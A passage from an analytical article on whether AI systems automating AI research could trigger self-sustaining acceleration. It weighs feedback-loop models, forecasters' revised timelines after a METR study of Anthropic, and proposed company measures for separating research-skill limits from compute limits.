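The model assumes a fixed stock of chips. If that stock can grow, there is a second, financial feedback loop: better AI systems bring in more revenue and investment, which pay for more chips and data. In the paper's fuller model, the strengths of the two loops add together. If the software loop had a strength of 0.6 and the financial loop 0.5, progress could accelerate by itself, although neither loop would be enough alone. That wouldn't be a software-driven explosion, and Cunningham and colleagues expect the larger economic loops to be slower. Local opposition can also interrupt them. It led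 to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

### Forecasters who changed their minds

In August 2025 METR asked forecasters how likely it was that growth in effective compute, which combines chips and software efficiency, would triple by 2029. The median answer was 20% among experts and 8% among superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of prediction. Since METR's study of Anthropic, several researchers who follow this question closely have come to expect a much larger acceleration, and sooner.

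Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI progress to speed up by less than a third in 2026. Rodriguez reports that Greenblatt now says he was seriously wrong and calls the study a big update towards expecting superintelligence within one to two years. Buck Shlegeris now puts the chance that AI companies build superintelligence within the next year at about one in three.

The AI Futures Project also revised its forecasts, according to *Quickly, There's No Time*, an article in Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter. Eli Lifland's median date for a superhuman AI researcher moved from around 2030 to 2027. He and his colleagues give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. The METR study was the largest single reason for the revisions. If the study is right, AI is speeding up progress five months earlier than in the *AI 2027* scenario.

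Mowshowitz agrees with the direction of the forecasters' revision but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at less than half. He also thinks they should have made it months earlier, based on what Anthropic and OpenAI had already said about their own progress.

Other evidence suggests that AI's contribution has grown within a year. Anthropic's staff reported an uplift of four times in April, about six in the summer and 12 in October. Anthropic also compared Claude's research decisions with those of human researchers. According to Cunningham and colleagues, Claude Mythos Preview beat the humans 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for Claude models released in 2025. This suggests that AI's weakness in research taste is shrinking. But Anthropic ran the test itself, and beating humans on individual decisions is easier than directing a research project for months.

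More uplift doesn't necessarily mean a higher feedback factor, because the models have improved too. The staff's figure doubled from 6 to 12, which is a gain of at least 15% per point only if the newer model was at most about 4.5 points better. Anthropic's own index has been rising by about 29 points a year, or 4.5 points in less than two months, and the two figures were a few months apart. If points on the two indexes are of similar size, even the staff's estimates imply a factor below 1.

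Superintelligence can arrive sooner even without a self-sustaining loop. Work that would have taken four years takes two if the pace doubles. For Lifland, halving the time left until 2030 would have given a date in 2028. To reach his median of 2027, he must also assume either that progress will accelerate further or that AI was already closer to the goal than he had thought.

METR's study supports a shift towards earlier dates, but it is much weaker evidence for continued acceleration. METR says it can't rule out much faster progress within six months. It hasn't published an estimate of how much each gain in capability adds to the next, and outsiders can't calculate one from the unredacted evidence.

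### Would better research skills settle the argument?

If AI overcame all three weaknesses, it could work for weeks without help, find the fault in a failed experiment and choose experiments as well as the best people. *Quickly, There's No Time* describes research taste as the main limit in the AI Futures Project's discussion, so Lifland and Kokotajlo would presumably expect an explosion to follow. Naam would expect faster progress but no explosion. Garicano and Imas's argument would also still apply, because research can get more expensive whoever does it.

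| Question | What the answer depends on |
|---|---|
| Can agents do weeks of research without help? | Long tasks and debugging |
| Can AI choose experiments as well as the best people? | Research taste |
| How much does a better model add to research? | All three weaknesses, and compute for experiments |
| Do improvements get harder to find faster than AI gets better at finding them? | Diminishing returns |
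| Can better software keep improving models on the same chips? | Compute |

Much of the dispute between Naam and the AI Futures Project is therefore about diminishing returns, and better scores on tests of research taste wouldn't resolve it. Part of Lambert's case is also about diminishing returns, so those scores wouldn't settle it either. In Interconnects, Lambert cites Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen's "complexity brake", the argument that each advance in understanding intelligence makes the next one harder.

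The effect of a better model on research is the hardest to classify. If a point on the index adds only 9% to research effort, AI may be picking poor experiments, or there may be too few chips to run good ones. Fixing AI's weaknesses would strengthen the feedback loop in the first case but do little in the second.

The weaknesses could also produce a loop that sustains itself for a while and then fades. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most with improvements that are easy to check, and some of these can yield only limited gains. If a program uses half of a chip's capacity, better code can make it at most twice as fast. The comparison with picking apples in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) fits this case too. Progress could speed up for several rounds while agents work through the easy improvements, then slow down when only those that require judgement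 remain. During those rounds, the pace of progress would look the same as in a lasting explosion.

### Which data would help?

Most existing tests of automated research measure software engineering and leave out how well AI generates ideas and decides which to pursue. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, make this criticism and propose measures that companies could collect as they work. Several of them could help to separate a shortage of research skill from a shortage of compute:

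| Measure | If AI's weaknesses are the limit | If compute is the limit |
|---|---|---|
| How researchers spend their time | They mostly choose experiments, debug and check AI's work | They mostly wait for experiments to run |
| Number of researchers | Extra staff still speed up progress | Extra staff make little difference |
| How the company divides its compute | More chips for experiments help little without better ideas | More chips for experiments bring faster progress |
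| AI's part in high-stakes decisions | People still make nearly all of them | AI makes many of them, but progress is no faster |

No single row would be conclusive. For example, researchers might spend their time checking AI's work because the company's safety rules require it. Chan, Padarath and colleagues therefore recommend using the measures together. They also suggest tracking the capital share, the fraction of the research budget spent on equipment such as chips instead of people. A rising capital share could mean that agents are replacing staff or that each experiment has become more expensive.

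To measure diminishing returns, researchers need the growth rates of research effort and software efficiency, which together give *r*. Cunningham and colleagues ask companies to publish both. They also ask companies to publish what they spend on staff, data, experiments and running AI researchers, and the share of technical advances that AI produces.

They also suggest a cheap survey. Managers would say how much faster their team would progress with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, or with both. Invented answers show how the results could differ:

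| Main limit | Twice the researchers | Twice the compute | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research labour | 60% faster | 10% faster | 80% faster |
| Compute | 10% faster | 60% faster | 80% faster |
| Diminishing returns | 10% faster | 10% faster | 20% faster |

Managers can misjudge this, as developers misjudged how much AI was speeding them up. A company could get better evidence by randomly giving some teams extra compute and others extra AI labour, which costs less than extra staff. To isolate the effect of research taste, it could give every team the same agents and chips, but have people choose the experiments in half the teams and agents choose them in the rest. If the teams where agents chose did just as well over several months, poor taste could no longer explain a slow feedback loop.

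Companies have commercial reasons to keep such results secret, as Anthropic's redactions showed. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* recommends that governments set up confidential reporting, possibly with industry-wide totals. Outside researchers could meanwhile estimate staff numbers and compute use from public sources. Industry totals would protect trade secrets but could hide the first company whose loop became self-sustaining, so a government would need to see each company's figures.
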